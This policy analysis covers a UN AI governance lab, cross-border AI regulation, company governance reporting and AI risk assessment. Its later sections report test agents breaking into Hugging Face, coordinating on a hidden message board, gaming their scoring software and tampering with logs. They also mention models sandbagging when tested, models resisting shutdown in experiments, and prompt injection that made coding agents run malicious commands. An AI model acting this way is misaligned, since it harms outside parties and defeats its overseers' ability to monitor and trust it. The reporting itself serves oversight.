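Suppose a Brazilian company makes software that ranks job applicants and sells it to employers in Spain, South Korea and Illinois. The EU's AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. South Korea's AI Basic Act has a category of "high-impact" AI that includes systems for recruitment decisions. Illinois has no risk categories and instead amended its Human Rights Act to cover employers' use of AI in hiring and other decisions about staff.

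The rules also start on different dates. The Illinois amendment took effect on 1 January 2026 and the Korean Act on 22 January. The EU's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the EU Act lists by purpose, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

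| Duty | EU | South Korea | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Seller manages risks throughout the tool's life | Seller sets up and runs a risk management plan | None, but the employer is liable if the tool has a discriminatory effect |
| Documentation | Seller keeps a technical file for ten years; tool records logs | Seller keeps documents on its safety and reliability measures | None in the statute |
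| Human oversight | Seller designs for it; employer assigns competent people | Seller provides for human management and supervision | None |
| Notice | Employer tells applicants and workers' representatives | Seller tells users in advance that the product relies on high-impact AI | Employer tells employees that it uses AI for these decisions |
| Registration | Seller enters the tool in an EU database before sale | None | None |

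That makes ten duties: five in the EU, four in South Korea and one in Illinois. A single evidence file could supply the proof for the six EU and Korean duties on risk assessment, documentation and human oversight. The three notices and the EU registration remain separate.

The share of work saved is probably higher than six out of ten, because a technical file can take months and a notice is a few paragraphs. But even for those six, the file isn't always enough. It can prove that the seller designed the tool so that a recruiter can overrule it, but not that a recruiter in Seville ever does. The company also has to appoint a representative in the EU, and South Korea requires one from larger foreign firms. Privacy law adds duties in all three places.

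The notice requirements are harder to merge than they look. The EU requires the employer to notify the applicant. Korea's Act requires the seller to notify the "user", whom it distinguishes from the person affected by a decision. In hiring, the user seems to be the employer. The Illinois statute refers to notice to "an employee" and lets the state's human rights department decide when and how to give it. A company could write one notice that covered all three laws, but it would still need to deliver it to different people at different times.

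Illinois has the shortest column, but its law is not necessarily the weakest. The EU and South Korea regulate how the company prepares, while Illinois mainly regulates what happens to applicants. A file with good results from bias tests would help an employer defend itself in Illinois, but the employer might need a different test. American employers have long used a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines, which compares groups' pass rates. If 60 of 200 men (30%) and 42 of 200 women (21%) get through the ranking, the ratio is 0.7, which is below the guidelines' four-fifths threshold and counts as a sign of discrimination. The AI Act requires sellers to examine their data for bias but sets no such threshold.

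Countries also have different rules on data about the groups that a bias test compares. American employers routinely ask applicants about race for statistical purposes. EU law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, and a company may use it to look for bias only under strict conditions, so the same test may be routine in Chicago but legally difficult in Madrid.

The terms "high-risk" and "high-impact" differ mostly in wording, which a table of equivalents would resolve. The EU and Korean files differ mostly in method, so a common standard for what goes in a file would help. The Illinois law differs from the EU and Korean laws more in purpose than in wording or method. Mutual recognition, which trade officials usually prefer, would do little for this company because the EU lets sellers of hiring tools assess themselves, so there is no independent certificate for a Korean regulator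 to accept. It would help more with products that need an outside examiner, such as many medical devices.

### What is known of the Lab's white paper

The white paper was supposed to make this kind of comparison useful to governments, but there is no confirmed public copy. On 9 September 2026, two months after the meeting for which the Lab had prepared the paper, UN ODET listed nine publications, none from the Lab. UN ODET had not announced the paper on its news page by 28 September, though it had publicised the Scientific Panel's report and a study of AI systems as digital public goods there. By 11 November UN ODET counted ten publications, and the tenth may be the white paper.

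Apart from the map and policy options that UN ODET promised at the launch, its contents are known only from people who described it. Chatham House reported in August that the Lab proposed "concrete steps" towards interoperable standards, and gave shared incident reporting and crisis protocols as examples.

Both examples are sensible places to start. With shared incident reporting, regulators would record harm from AI in the same format, so that other countries could learn from a failure in one. At the United Nations session, the United Arab Emirates' science and technology adviser said that no such system exists. Various monitors track failures voluntarily, but regulators may not learn of a failure abroad before the same thing happens in their own country. A crisis protocol sets out in advance who contacts whom, and what information they share, when a failure spreads across borders. Governments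 can agree to either without changing what their laws allow companies to do.

They still have to decide what goes on the incident report form. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harm from AI, pointed out that incident reports tend to describe the model and leave out the person it harmed. For the hiring tool, a report without the applicant's age, sex or ethnicity would be almost useless, because the harm is a pattern in how the tool treats different groups of applicants.

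In Geneva, Gill also presented a set of "pathways" to interoperability. He did not say that they came from the white paper, but they probably overlap with it, since he had just cited evidence from the Lab's work. He explained only one of them, linking regulatory sandboxes. A sandbox is a scheme in which companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision before general release. If Spain and Brazil linked theirs, the ranking tool could go through one trial with both regulators watching, and each would see the other's evidence. Neither would have to approve the tool based on that evidence. Gill stressed that the pathways were guideposts, not recommendations or a fixed plan.

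These descriptions don't specify which countries the map covers or whether it lists individual duties, which are the details that matter most to a user. A map that sorts countries into "risk-based" and "principles-based" can help a diplomat prepare for a meeting, but it would not help the Brazilian company assemble its file.

### The case for shared proof

Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica, who co-chaired the Geneva session, opened it by saying that the world had enough AI principles. "It needs a common way to prove they're being implemented," she said. On this view, countries could keep different laws as long as a safety claim made under one country's law could be checked under another's.

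She based the argument on who currently produces the evidence. In 2025, by her figures, US institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and institutions in the rest of the world 13. The United States also had about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. Countries and companies with that much capacity have more say over which risks people measure, which tests count and which languages the tests cover. If everyone else merely agrees to the principles, the same few institutions will still decide what it takes to meet them.

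Costa Rica therefore proposed "minimal viable interoperability", with five parts to advance before the next Global Dialogue in May 2027:

- shared terminology
- comparable risk classifications
- consistent documentation
- interoperable incident reporting
- methods for evaluating AI in several languages

Mutual recognition of testing, auditing and certification would come later. Countries could adopt the parts in an order that suited their institutions.

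Chatham House endorsed the plan and called its parts technical, "not overtly political". That seems right for terminology and incident forms but too optimistic for risk classification, which determines which companies face the strictest duties. Governments could, within ten months, publish a table that translates between their categories, but changing the categories would take legislation.

The argument for shared proof is persuasive as far as principles go, because one more declaration would add little. The Scientific Panel documented about 40 governance models and ethical guidelines, and a member told the session that people rarely test them. When somebody does, the tester is usually the company that developed the system.

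Proving that an AI system works can also be difficult, though. Celeste Saulo, who heads the World Meteorological Organization, explained that weather services trust each other's forecasts because they can compare them with the actual weather. Employers can't check a hiring tool this way, because they learn how the chosen applicants turned out but not how the rejected ones would have done. That makes it very hard for a regulator to test whether the tool's ranking was right, although it can test whether the ranking treats groups differently.

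Shared tests also spread their mistakes to every country that relies on them. Buolamwini told the session that respected AI benchmarks had included few people from the global majority, sometimes under 5% of the sample, so developers thought they were making progress when they were not. Pakistan's delegate argued that a country cannot trust what it has no means to assess. A test report from another country therefore proves little to a ministry where no one can interpret it.

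Joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes already come close to what Bogantes Zamora had in mind. Qinghua Lu, a Scientific Panel member from Australia's national research agency, described how each institute tested language models in its own languages, using a common method, before they compared results. This gave them better evidence than any one country could have produced.

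### What others already do, and what the Lab could add

The Lab came late to this work. The OECD, which has more staff and experience, already has AI principles, a definition of AI that European lawmakers borrowed, a monitor of AI incidents and a large catalogue of national policies. It also runs the Hiroshima process's reporting framework, through which companies report on themselves. *Bridging frameworks*, an article on the OECD's website in September 2026, provides a crosswalk between the new version of that framework and the EU's AI rules, showing where they overlap and where they differ. In its submission to the Global Dialogue, the OECD (2026) described interoperability as something it already promotes.

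The standards bodies work at a more technical level. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have published common vocabularies, and together with the ITU they have mapped their AI projects to avoid duplication. The IEC's delegate in Geneva described standards as the link between broad principles, national law and what industry builds. Standards can also have legal force. In the EU, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the matching part of the AI Act. But those standards were late, which was one of the European Commission's main reasons for proposing to delay the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. Countries are formally equal in the IEC, with one member each, but poor countries find it harder to send engineers to years of committee meetings.

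Pairs of governments have also built crosswalks, which map one country's AI framework onto another's. A draft by the Internet Governance Forum's Policy Network on AI noted that the United States and Singapore had matched the US standards institute's risk management framework to AI Verify, Singapore's testing toolkit. The first gap the network listed was the lack of a globally accepted framework for aligning regional efforts. It also said that most existing frameworks are abstract and give little detail on how to carry them out. The Forum has the same limitation, since it produces discussion papers and takes no decisions. Its strength is its openness. One workshop, summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #97 Interoperability of AI Governance*, had speakers from the British government and China's internet registry.

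There are already many maps of AI governance too, so another general one from Valencia would add little. For the same Geneva meeting, UNESCO's *Governing AI Nine Emerging Approaches for Lawmakers Worldwide* (2026) sorted laws and bills from every region into nine types to give legislators a range of options. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* discusses three more tools and argues that separate institutions can stay coherent without converging on one model if they are well connected.

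Article-by-article crosswalks are missing for countries whose rules nobody has an interest in mapping. The United States and Singapore could produce their own, but no one is likely to match Kenya's rules to Vietnam's unless a body like the Lab does it. The UN's broader membership gives the Lab a better claim to try than the OECD, which has 38 members. The Lab could also draft model agreements. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* proposed a "Regulatory Interoperability Mechanism" with minimum documentation requirements, templates for mutual recognition and a UN platform to help countries use them. Templates suit a small office because its staff write them once and many governments can adapt them.

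A connecting role for the Lab also fits the wider argument of Komaitis (2026) in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*. Komaitis was responding to a call by more than 30 mostly European countries for tighter control of the most advanced AI, including a possible new international institution. He prefers separate bodies with separate jobs, linked by common standards, as on the internet. The analogy is weaker on incentives, because computer networks had to adopt the internet's protocols to connect, while a regulator loses nothing immediately by ignoring the Lab's crosswalk.

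So far the Lab has not published a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements in different countries' AI rules. The clearest sign of success would be a regulator in one country using the Lab's table to accept a file that a company had prepared for a regulator in another.

### How the work can fail

Two laws can contain the same requirements even if one of them is not enforced. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of its high-risk duties. The maximum under the Korean Act is 30 million won, less than 20,000 euros, and a company that neglects human oversight can be fined only if it ignores an order to correct the problem. The Korean government also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. These differences don't make South Korea's law a bad one, and its companies may well comply, but a crosswalk that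 only records whether each law contains a requirement doesn't show them. A foreign regulator who relies on it may be assuming that inspections have taken place when they have not.

The remedy is to add columns for enforcement, such as how many inspectors a country has and how many cases they have opened. That would be awkward for a UN office because it would have to publish unflattering facts about its member states.

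Countries can also end up agreeing on only the weakest rules. The Emirati adviser warned the United Nations session that a single standard risks a "lowest common denominator outcome". In the hiring example, notice is the only duty that all three laws share. If negotiators kept only that duty, they would drop risk assessment, documentation and human oversight. People would have to be told about a hiring tool, but nobody would be required to check it.

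Companies can avoid this by preparing one file to the strictest standard and using it everywhere. The strictest regulator, often the EU, then in effect sets the rules for everyone. Pakistan's delegate objected to this, asking for interoperability to be a bridge and not a way for "the rules of a few" to bind the many. A crosswalk can at least list the extra duties in separate rows, so that each government can decide whether to adopt them.

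The last danger is that the map goes out of date. The Digital Omnibus, which delayed the EU's high-risk duties, came into force on 27 July 2026, three weeks after the Geneva meeting and six days before those duties were due to begin. The Commission had proposed a delay the previous November, so careful drafters would have expected it, but any table with the old date became wrong that day. The Illinois column may also go out of date, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

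The technology also changes. Gill said the Lab had found in its work a shift from checking a fixed model once to overseeing systems that use tools, act in several steps and change over time. A file that described the ranking tool accurately at launch may no longer be accurate after an update that lets the tool interview applicants.

A usable crosswalk therefore needs a date on every row, a record of changes and someone in each country who reports amendments. With 20 countries and 50 duties, it would have 1,000 cells. Keeping them current would be a large and permanent part of the job for the half-dozen people that Spain's money might pay for.

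## Finding out how companies govern their AI

The Lab's second workstream deals with what a company's staff do in practice, for example when a product is late and the internal safety review isn't finished. A crosswalk can't show this because it covers only what regulators in different countries ask of the company. The workstream's staff are to write an "insights report" on how companies apply AI governance frameworks.

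The UN has disclosed little about this work. Digital Watch reported that it covers how companies put AI governance frameworks into practice and what difficulties they meet. The findings should inform UN discussions of trustworthy AI, transparency, accountability, human oversight and human rights. In its launch release, UN ODET promised to cover industry "globally", but it named no contributing company and described no method apart from the workshops.

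There are no public findings yet. Neither the report nor the white paper was among the publications that UN ODET listed in late September. UN ODET had added one title by November, which could be the report, the white paper or something else.

### How to study a company's AI governance

Researchers first have to choose whom to ask, and a company's role matters as much as its size. For example, one company might train a general AI model, a second might build a hiring tool on it, and a supermarket might use the tool to hire cashiers. The toolmaker can test for bias, while the supermarket mostly controls whether a manager reads the applications that the tool ranked low. In its questionnaire for companies, the OECD (2026) now has different questions for model developers, application developers and "deployers", the organisations that use AI.

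Users of AI are often harder to study than developers. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a machine transcript of the Global Dialogue's last afternoon, a board member of an American hospital foundation describes hospitals that use large language models, small language models, systems they built themselves and products from outside suppliers at the same time. A researcher who asks such a hospital for its AI policy may get a document that covers only one of the four.

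Two sizes of company, three roles and the UN's five regional groups make 30 combinations. Two companies per combination and three interviews per company would make 180 interviews. Six people each doing two a week, including preparation and writing up, would need 15 weeks. That is more than twice the time between the Lab's workshops and the Geneva meeting, so the Lab's first report can't be based on such a study unless the staff did most of the work before the launch.

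The researchers would then ask each company for its written policy, the minutes of whatever committee approves AI products, test results and a log of incidents. They would interview the person who wrote the policy and, separately, an engineer or buyer who has to follow it.

Checking the policy against practice works best in both directions. Researchers can take a sample of approved products and see whether staff ran the tests mentioned in the forms. They can also list the AI tools in use, from software invoices and network logs, and look for an approval for each one. If a company uses 40 tools and has 31 approvals on file, nine got past the review, and a researcher would not find them by reading only the 31 files. *Key takeaways from the AI governance roundtable at Loeb's AI Summit*, from the law firm Loeb & Loeb, reports several participants as saying that some tools "slip through without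 review".

### Closed rooms and public documents

People make admissions like that more readily when they won't be quoted by name. Many policy meetings therefore follow the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. A compliance officer can then say that her company's review is a formality without being publicly identified. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the Forum for Cooperation on AI held its July 2026 dialogue under this rule.

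Another roundtable, which brought together regulators, academics and businesses outside the technology sector, led to the National University of Singapore's *AI Adoption Among Non-tech Corporates* (2026). The paper's first conclusion, which few companies would publish about themselves, was that governance frameworks are often too abstract to guide daily work, resulting in "shallow compliance or inaction".

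Outsiders can't check any of it. "Several participants" could mean three people out of eight or three out of eighty, and all of them could work for banks. But anyone can compare a public document with what happened later, although the company's lawyers will have reviewed it first.

Public documents also don't show whether a company that publishes no AI assessment has conducted one. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO examined public information from nearly 3,000 companies in 11 sectors and concluded that 72% conduct no AI impact assessments, as Thomson Reuters reported. The 72% is therefore the share with no publicly visible assessment, and the share that conducts none is presumably lower. The same caution applies to another figure from the study, given in Altiorem's *Responsible AI in practice*, that 13% of the companies align their strategy with a formal framework.

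The Lab could use closed workshops to learn where the problems are and then look for evidence that it can publish. If participants say that AI tools bypass review, for instance, the staff could ask ten companies how many of their tools have done so, then publish the totals without naming the companies.

### What others have already collected

The largest public set of company statements about AI governance comes from the reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD opened it in February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. A company answers a long questionnaire about risks, testing, security and incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers under the company's name.

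By the end of November 2026 the OECD listed 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They came from roughly 45 organisations, since many filed in both years. The organisations ranged from Microsoft to the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. The 2026 reports cover nine countries, but 25 of the 35 came from France, Japan and the United States, and none came from China, Africa or Latin America. In May more than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version of the questionnaire, but six months later fewer than half of them had a 2026 report on the list. Neither Amazon, which had filed in 2025, nor the French developer Mistral had one.

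The OECD does not review or verify the answers, and some questions can be answered with little detail. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the original questionnaire, allowed a yes-or-no answer on whether a company used incident reports to identify risks. OpenAI answered only "yes."

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* examined the first 20 submissions. In announcing the results, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more secure, but the evidence for those steps is the developers' own descriptions. The more detailed findings in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* are more useful. Larger technology firms had more advanced evaluation methods, and companies that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts, where the public can't see it.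 The OECD also conceded that the reports were sometimes hard to compare.

Published safety frameworks are more specific. They list dangerous capabilities that a developer's models might acquire and commit the developer to precautions at set thresholds. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), for example, explains that a model with a "High" capability score needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with a "Critical" score needs them before further development. Readers can hold the company to these requirements, though the company can change them.

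The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, found in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came near a danger threshold. These four and xAI had published safety frameworks. The institute told the other four developers it examined, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, to publish full ones. It also criticised the existing frameworks for vague thresholds and unclear authority. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's safety advisory group, and at Google DeepMind it isn't clear who besides the executives could stop a release.

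The index is the most ambitious attempt to score companies from outside. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, from benchmark results to protection for whistleblowers. They also sent the nine companies a survey, which five answered. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came top with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

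The rank order is probably more informative than the letter grades, because a different panel could easily have graded more leniently. Some indicators also measure agreement with the institute more than safety practice. Two examples are whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence.

| Source | Coverage | Method | Main figures |
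|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima reports (OECD) | Roughly 45 organisations, mostly in rich countries | Companies answer a questionnaire; nobody verifies it | 60 reports by November 2026 |
| Safety frameworks | Five of nine leading developers | Each developer writes its own | Four of the five weakened their pledges to pause |
| Safety index (Future of Life Institute) | Nine leading developers | Seven experts grade public evidence and survey answers | Best grade C+; three failures |
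| Company data study (Thomson Reuters) | 2,972 companies in 11 sectors | Researchers read public information | 72% with no visible AI impact assessment |

All four depend mainly on what companies choose to write down. The Lab's staff could add the most by talking to companies that use AI in Africa, Latin America and the poorer parts of Asia, which hardly appear in the Hiroshima reports and don't appear in the index.

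### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools. During the test, agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a platform where developers share AI models.

Fifteen months earlier, OpenAI had answered a question about secure testing in its Hiroshima report. It wrote that it ran certain kinds of tests in environments with restricted access, audit logging and security monitoring, and that it monitored advanced agents in real time to "track and enforce safe behavior".

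Three outside investigators later spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. More than a thousand agents in separate test environments used the board, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). The agents also worked together to trick the scoring software into accepting cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs.

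OpenAI's answer about restricted access may have been true, but it covered only which people could enter the test environment, not whether an agent could get out. The sentence about enforcing safe behaviour in real time is much harder to reconcile with an attack that lasted for days. Either the monitoring did not cover these tests, it missed the attack, or nobody acted on what it found in time. Readers of the 2025 report could not have seen any of these weaknesses.

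OpenAI gave the investigators access, and they stated that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* still objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get. Six days is also short compared with the weeks or months that METR acknowledges it could take to trace such behaviour back to its causes in training, which it has called for investigations to do, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

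In September OpenAI confirmed a separate incident, in which its agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. The company said it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing such events and promised a framework within weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

A report based on the Valencia workshops would almost certainly have missed the weakness. The events the investigators examined began on 26 June, four weeks after the workshops, so nobody there could have described them. An engineer speaking off the record might have given a useful warning that her company guarded its test environments less carefully than its finished products, but only if she knew this and somebody asked about testing.

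The other sources did little better. The Future of Life Institute's experts gave OpenAI the highest risk assessment score of the nine companies, partly because of its work with external testers. They came closest when they recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before it rolls models out to staff, instead of afterwards. OpenAI's safeguards for "High" models were a condition of release, but an evaluation can take place well before release. The ITU had pointed out in 2025 that companies often test for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, without verifying that a system is safe or reliable, but the harm at OpenAI came from a dangerous-capability test itself.

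To establish what had happened, the investigators needed access to OpenAI's premises and the freedom to publish. The Lab has no power to demand either, but it could ask every company in its study who would investigate a serious incident, what records the investigators would see and who could edit their report.

### When companies help to write the findings

ICNL, a group that works on laws affecting civil society, warns that without civil society, AI governance could be left largely to industry, whose interests don't always match the public's. At the closing session in Geneva, Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, urged the UN to ask people around the world what they hope for and fear from AI, and not to listen only to "a few companies, investors, or powerful actors".

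The Hiroshima framework shows how industry can shape a project without acting in bad faith. The OECD designed it "informed by leading AI developers", according to Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025). Companies that took part then strongly opposed any ranking of the reports because they thought it would penalise honesty. They have a point, since a company that admits to failures would rank below one that hides them. But companies have now advised on the questions, answer them without outside checks, and resist having their reports compared. Industry could come to shape the Lab in the same way, especially as García Robles knows European industry well from her previous job and may turn to people she has worked with.

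The case for relying on companies is that they have the knowledge. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and not an industry spokesman, told the United Nations meeting that companies know "far more" than governments and the public about how capable and safe their systems are. Also, only people who have sat on a review committee can explain why a sensible rule fails in the last week of a quarter.

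Companies are the best source on what they do, but they are poor judges of whether it is enough. It can also be hard to tell whether their remarks are evidence or lobbying. Participants in the Loeb & Loeb roundtable consistently complained that slow reviews and approvals hold back innovation. This may accurately describe a badly run process, but a company that wanted lighter rules would say the same thing.

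A list of participants would help readers judge the complaint, which would carry less weight if it came from companies that sell AI while their customers wanted more checks. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* reports that, of the 180 people who attended the organisation's Geneva event in July, 17 came from industry and 70 from civil society. The Lab could publish a similar breakdown of its own participants, and name the organisations that agree to it, without attributing remarks to anyone.

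It should also publish how it chose the companies, what it asked them, and whether its staff saw any records or only heard descriptions. It could disclose which contributors read the draft and what they asked the staff to change, using the Hugging Face investigators' statement about redactions as a model.

The report should also record disagreement. The Future of Life Institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether all seven gave a company a C or some gave it a B and others a D. Writing "participants agreed that" also hides such differences. If a company's compliance chief thinks its review committee works and a union representative thinks it is a formality, the Lab should print both views with their reasons. ODET's disclaimer that the findings are those of "the contributing experts" is little use to a reader who doesn't know who the experts are.

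## Assessing the risks of AI

Spanish officials have said that the Lab will assess AI's risks, a task missing from ODET's own description, but they have not said so consistently. On 22 April 2026, Sánchez opened the Scientific Panel's first meeting in Madrid and described the Lab as a place where governments and businesses were defining standards, according to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (2026). In date order, the descriptions are:

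| Date | Source | What the Lab does | Risk task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Invest in Spain | Research on AI standards and policies, "as well as risk classification" | Yes |
| 15 April 2026 | La Moncloa | Interoperability and how industry applies AI governance | No |
| 21 April 2026 | Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation | Acts as "a knowledge producer for AI governance" | No |
| 22 April 2026 | La Moncloa | Hosts governments and businesses "jointly defining the standards" | No |
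| 28 May 2026 | UN ODET | Networks, "comparative analysis of AI policy landscapes", new cooperative tools | No |
| 28 May 2026 | La Moncloa | Measures AI's impact through "international governance, risk assessment, multilateral cooperation" and support for the Compact | Yes |
| Launch coverage | Diari València | Provides insights into AI and will "evaluate its potential risks" | Yes |

Officials described the Lab's subjects in some detail on 15 April, and they would probably have mentioned a programme of risk assessment if Spain and ODET had agreed on one. The Spanish sentence from May is also loosely written. It lists risk assessment as one of four ways to measure AI's impact, but another of the four is support for the Global Digital Compact, which is not a form of measurement. Diari València repeated the government's wording, so its article is not independent evidence.

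"Risk classification" may have meant only comparing countries' risk classes, which is part of the interoperability work that ODET says the Lab does. Or the plan may have been broader in 2025, and ODET may have narrowed it after the General Assembly created a panel of scientists to assess risks. Spain and ODET have not published their agreement, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. The Lab has no announced programme for assessing AI's risks. In September, UN ODET's publications page had one general assessment of them, written by the Scientific Panel.

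### Three jobs with one name

"Risk assessment" can mean classifying uses of AI by the harm they could do, reviewing published evidence, or testing AI models directly. These jobs need different people, and an office that can do one may be unable to do the others.

To classify a use of AI, an official first considers what the system does and whom it affects. She then lists what could go wrong, judges how serious, likely and reversible each harm would be, and puts the use in a category that carries legal duties. The setting often matters more than the model. Suppose a chatbot gets one answer in a hundred wrong. If a hospital uses it to draft 10,000 sets of notes, doctors who read the drafts might catch 95 of the 100 errors. If 10,000 people at home ask it about their symptoms, there may be nobody to catch the errors. The second use is common. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report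 of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), one in four chatbot conversations reportedly relates to health or wellness. Classification works less well for models that can attempt almost any task, because officials can only classify the uses they foresee.

Reviewers begin with a question, such as whether AI reduces employment among young people. They search for studies, discard the weak ones, compare the rest and state how confident they are. Then they collect comments from other experts and, on an international panel, agree on the wording. The Panel's members cited a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, and effects near zero in Denmark. They took this as a sign that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the two studies also looked at different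 groups of workers.

Testers choose a dangerous ability to look for, build tasks that require it, and run the model on them many times, sometimes with the developer's safety filters switched off. They score the attempts, read the logs to see how the model succeeded or cheated, and compare the results with what skilled people can do.

| | Classifying uses | Reviewing evidence | Testing models |
|---|---|---|---|
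| Staff | A few lawyers and people who know the sector | Scientists from many fields, with editors | Engineers, subject experts and security staff |
| Access to models | None | None | A downloadable model, or the developer's permission |
| Time | Weeks to draft a list, often years to make it law | Months | Days or weeks per model, after years of building tests |
| What the Lab is known to have | A remit to compare policies, and contacts among regulators and companies | Contacts with experts, but no mandate | No announced testers, computing power or access |

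The Lab's staff could therefore start comparing risk classes straight away, and could help with a review if the Panel's members asked. They could not test a leading model with the resources ODET has announced. ODET has not said that the Lab may run AI models on the UN's servers at Quart de Poblet.

### The Scientific Panel

The General Assembly gave the job of reviewing evidence to the Scientific Panel, which describes itself as the only standing UN mechanism with a mandate to make regular scientific assessments of AI. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, eight of them in Africa. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and the other countries have one. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. They first met in person in April, in the lower house of the Spanish parliament, with Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

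They had little time between electing the co-chairs in March and publishing the preliminary report on 1 July, and held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The preliminary report reviews existing research, as their mandate requires, and the first full report is due in 2027. They may inform policy but not prescribe it. The General Assembly also barred them from considering military uses of AI, so the report does not cover autonomous weapons.

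The Panel's members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. ODET runs their secretariat, with Gill as coordinator, so it handles the Panel's money and logistics while also running its own programmes. The money comes from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. To protect the science, three people from the United Nations University help with editing and drafting, and they answer to the Panel on the content.

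ODET says the Lab supports the Panel, but the preliminary report shows no sign of this. The Panel credits 21 people, including Gill and nine rapporteurs from other UN bodies. García Robles isn't among them, and the credits don't mention the Lab. This may just be because the Lab opened only five weeks before the report came out.

Reviews of this kind already overlap. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts wrote with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The Panel covers a broader subject, and the UN's members appointed it, which may give its conclusions more weight with governments that had no part in the other report. A third review, from Valencia, would add little to either.

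### What the Panel found

The preliminary report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety. To assess capabilities, the Panel's members relied largely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. One study found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months.

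The benefits of AI depend heavily on the context in which it is used. AI helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and saved thousands of them from blindness because a care network was already in place to treat them. Translation software has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language that seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

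Some of AI's harms are already large. People have made sexualised deepfakes of an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South. Attackers who hid instructions in documents and code got widely used AI coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

Companies produced 91% of 2025's notable AI models, so they make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. Governments mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel concluded that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill" without independent testing of the kind that drugs and aircraft go through.

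For the Lab, the most important finding is that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than people can measure or govern them. Test scores can mislead because a model may have memorised the answers during training, and once every leading model scores close to 100%, a test can't show which is more capable. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested, and could give weaker answers to questions about dangerous abilities. Agents are harder to test because they use tools over long tasks and may affect one another, so testing one model alone can miss what several would do together.

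Policymakers face what the Panel calls an "evidence dilemma". They can act before the evidence is good, or wait for better evidence and risk acting too late. The Panel's members suggest testing models in working environments instead of with quizzes, studying more closely what happens inside them, and monitoring them after release. All of these take more resources than quizzes, and some require deeper access than developers now give to outsiders.

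The evidence that measurement is falling behind is strong because it comes from the tests themselves. The Panel's evidence on loss of control was weaker. It came partly from laboratory experiments in which models broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and experimenters can set up situations that rarely occur elsewhere. The break-in at Hugging Face, which happened too late for the report, is better evidence that agents can do serious harm that their developer did not intend.

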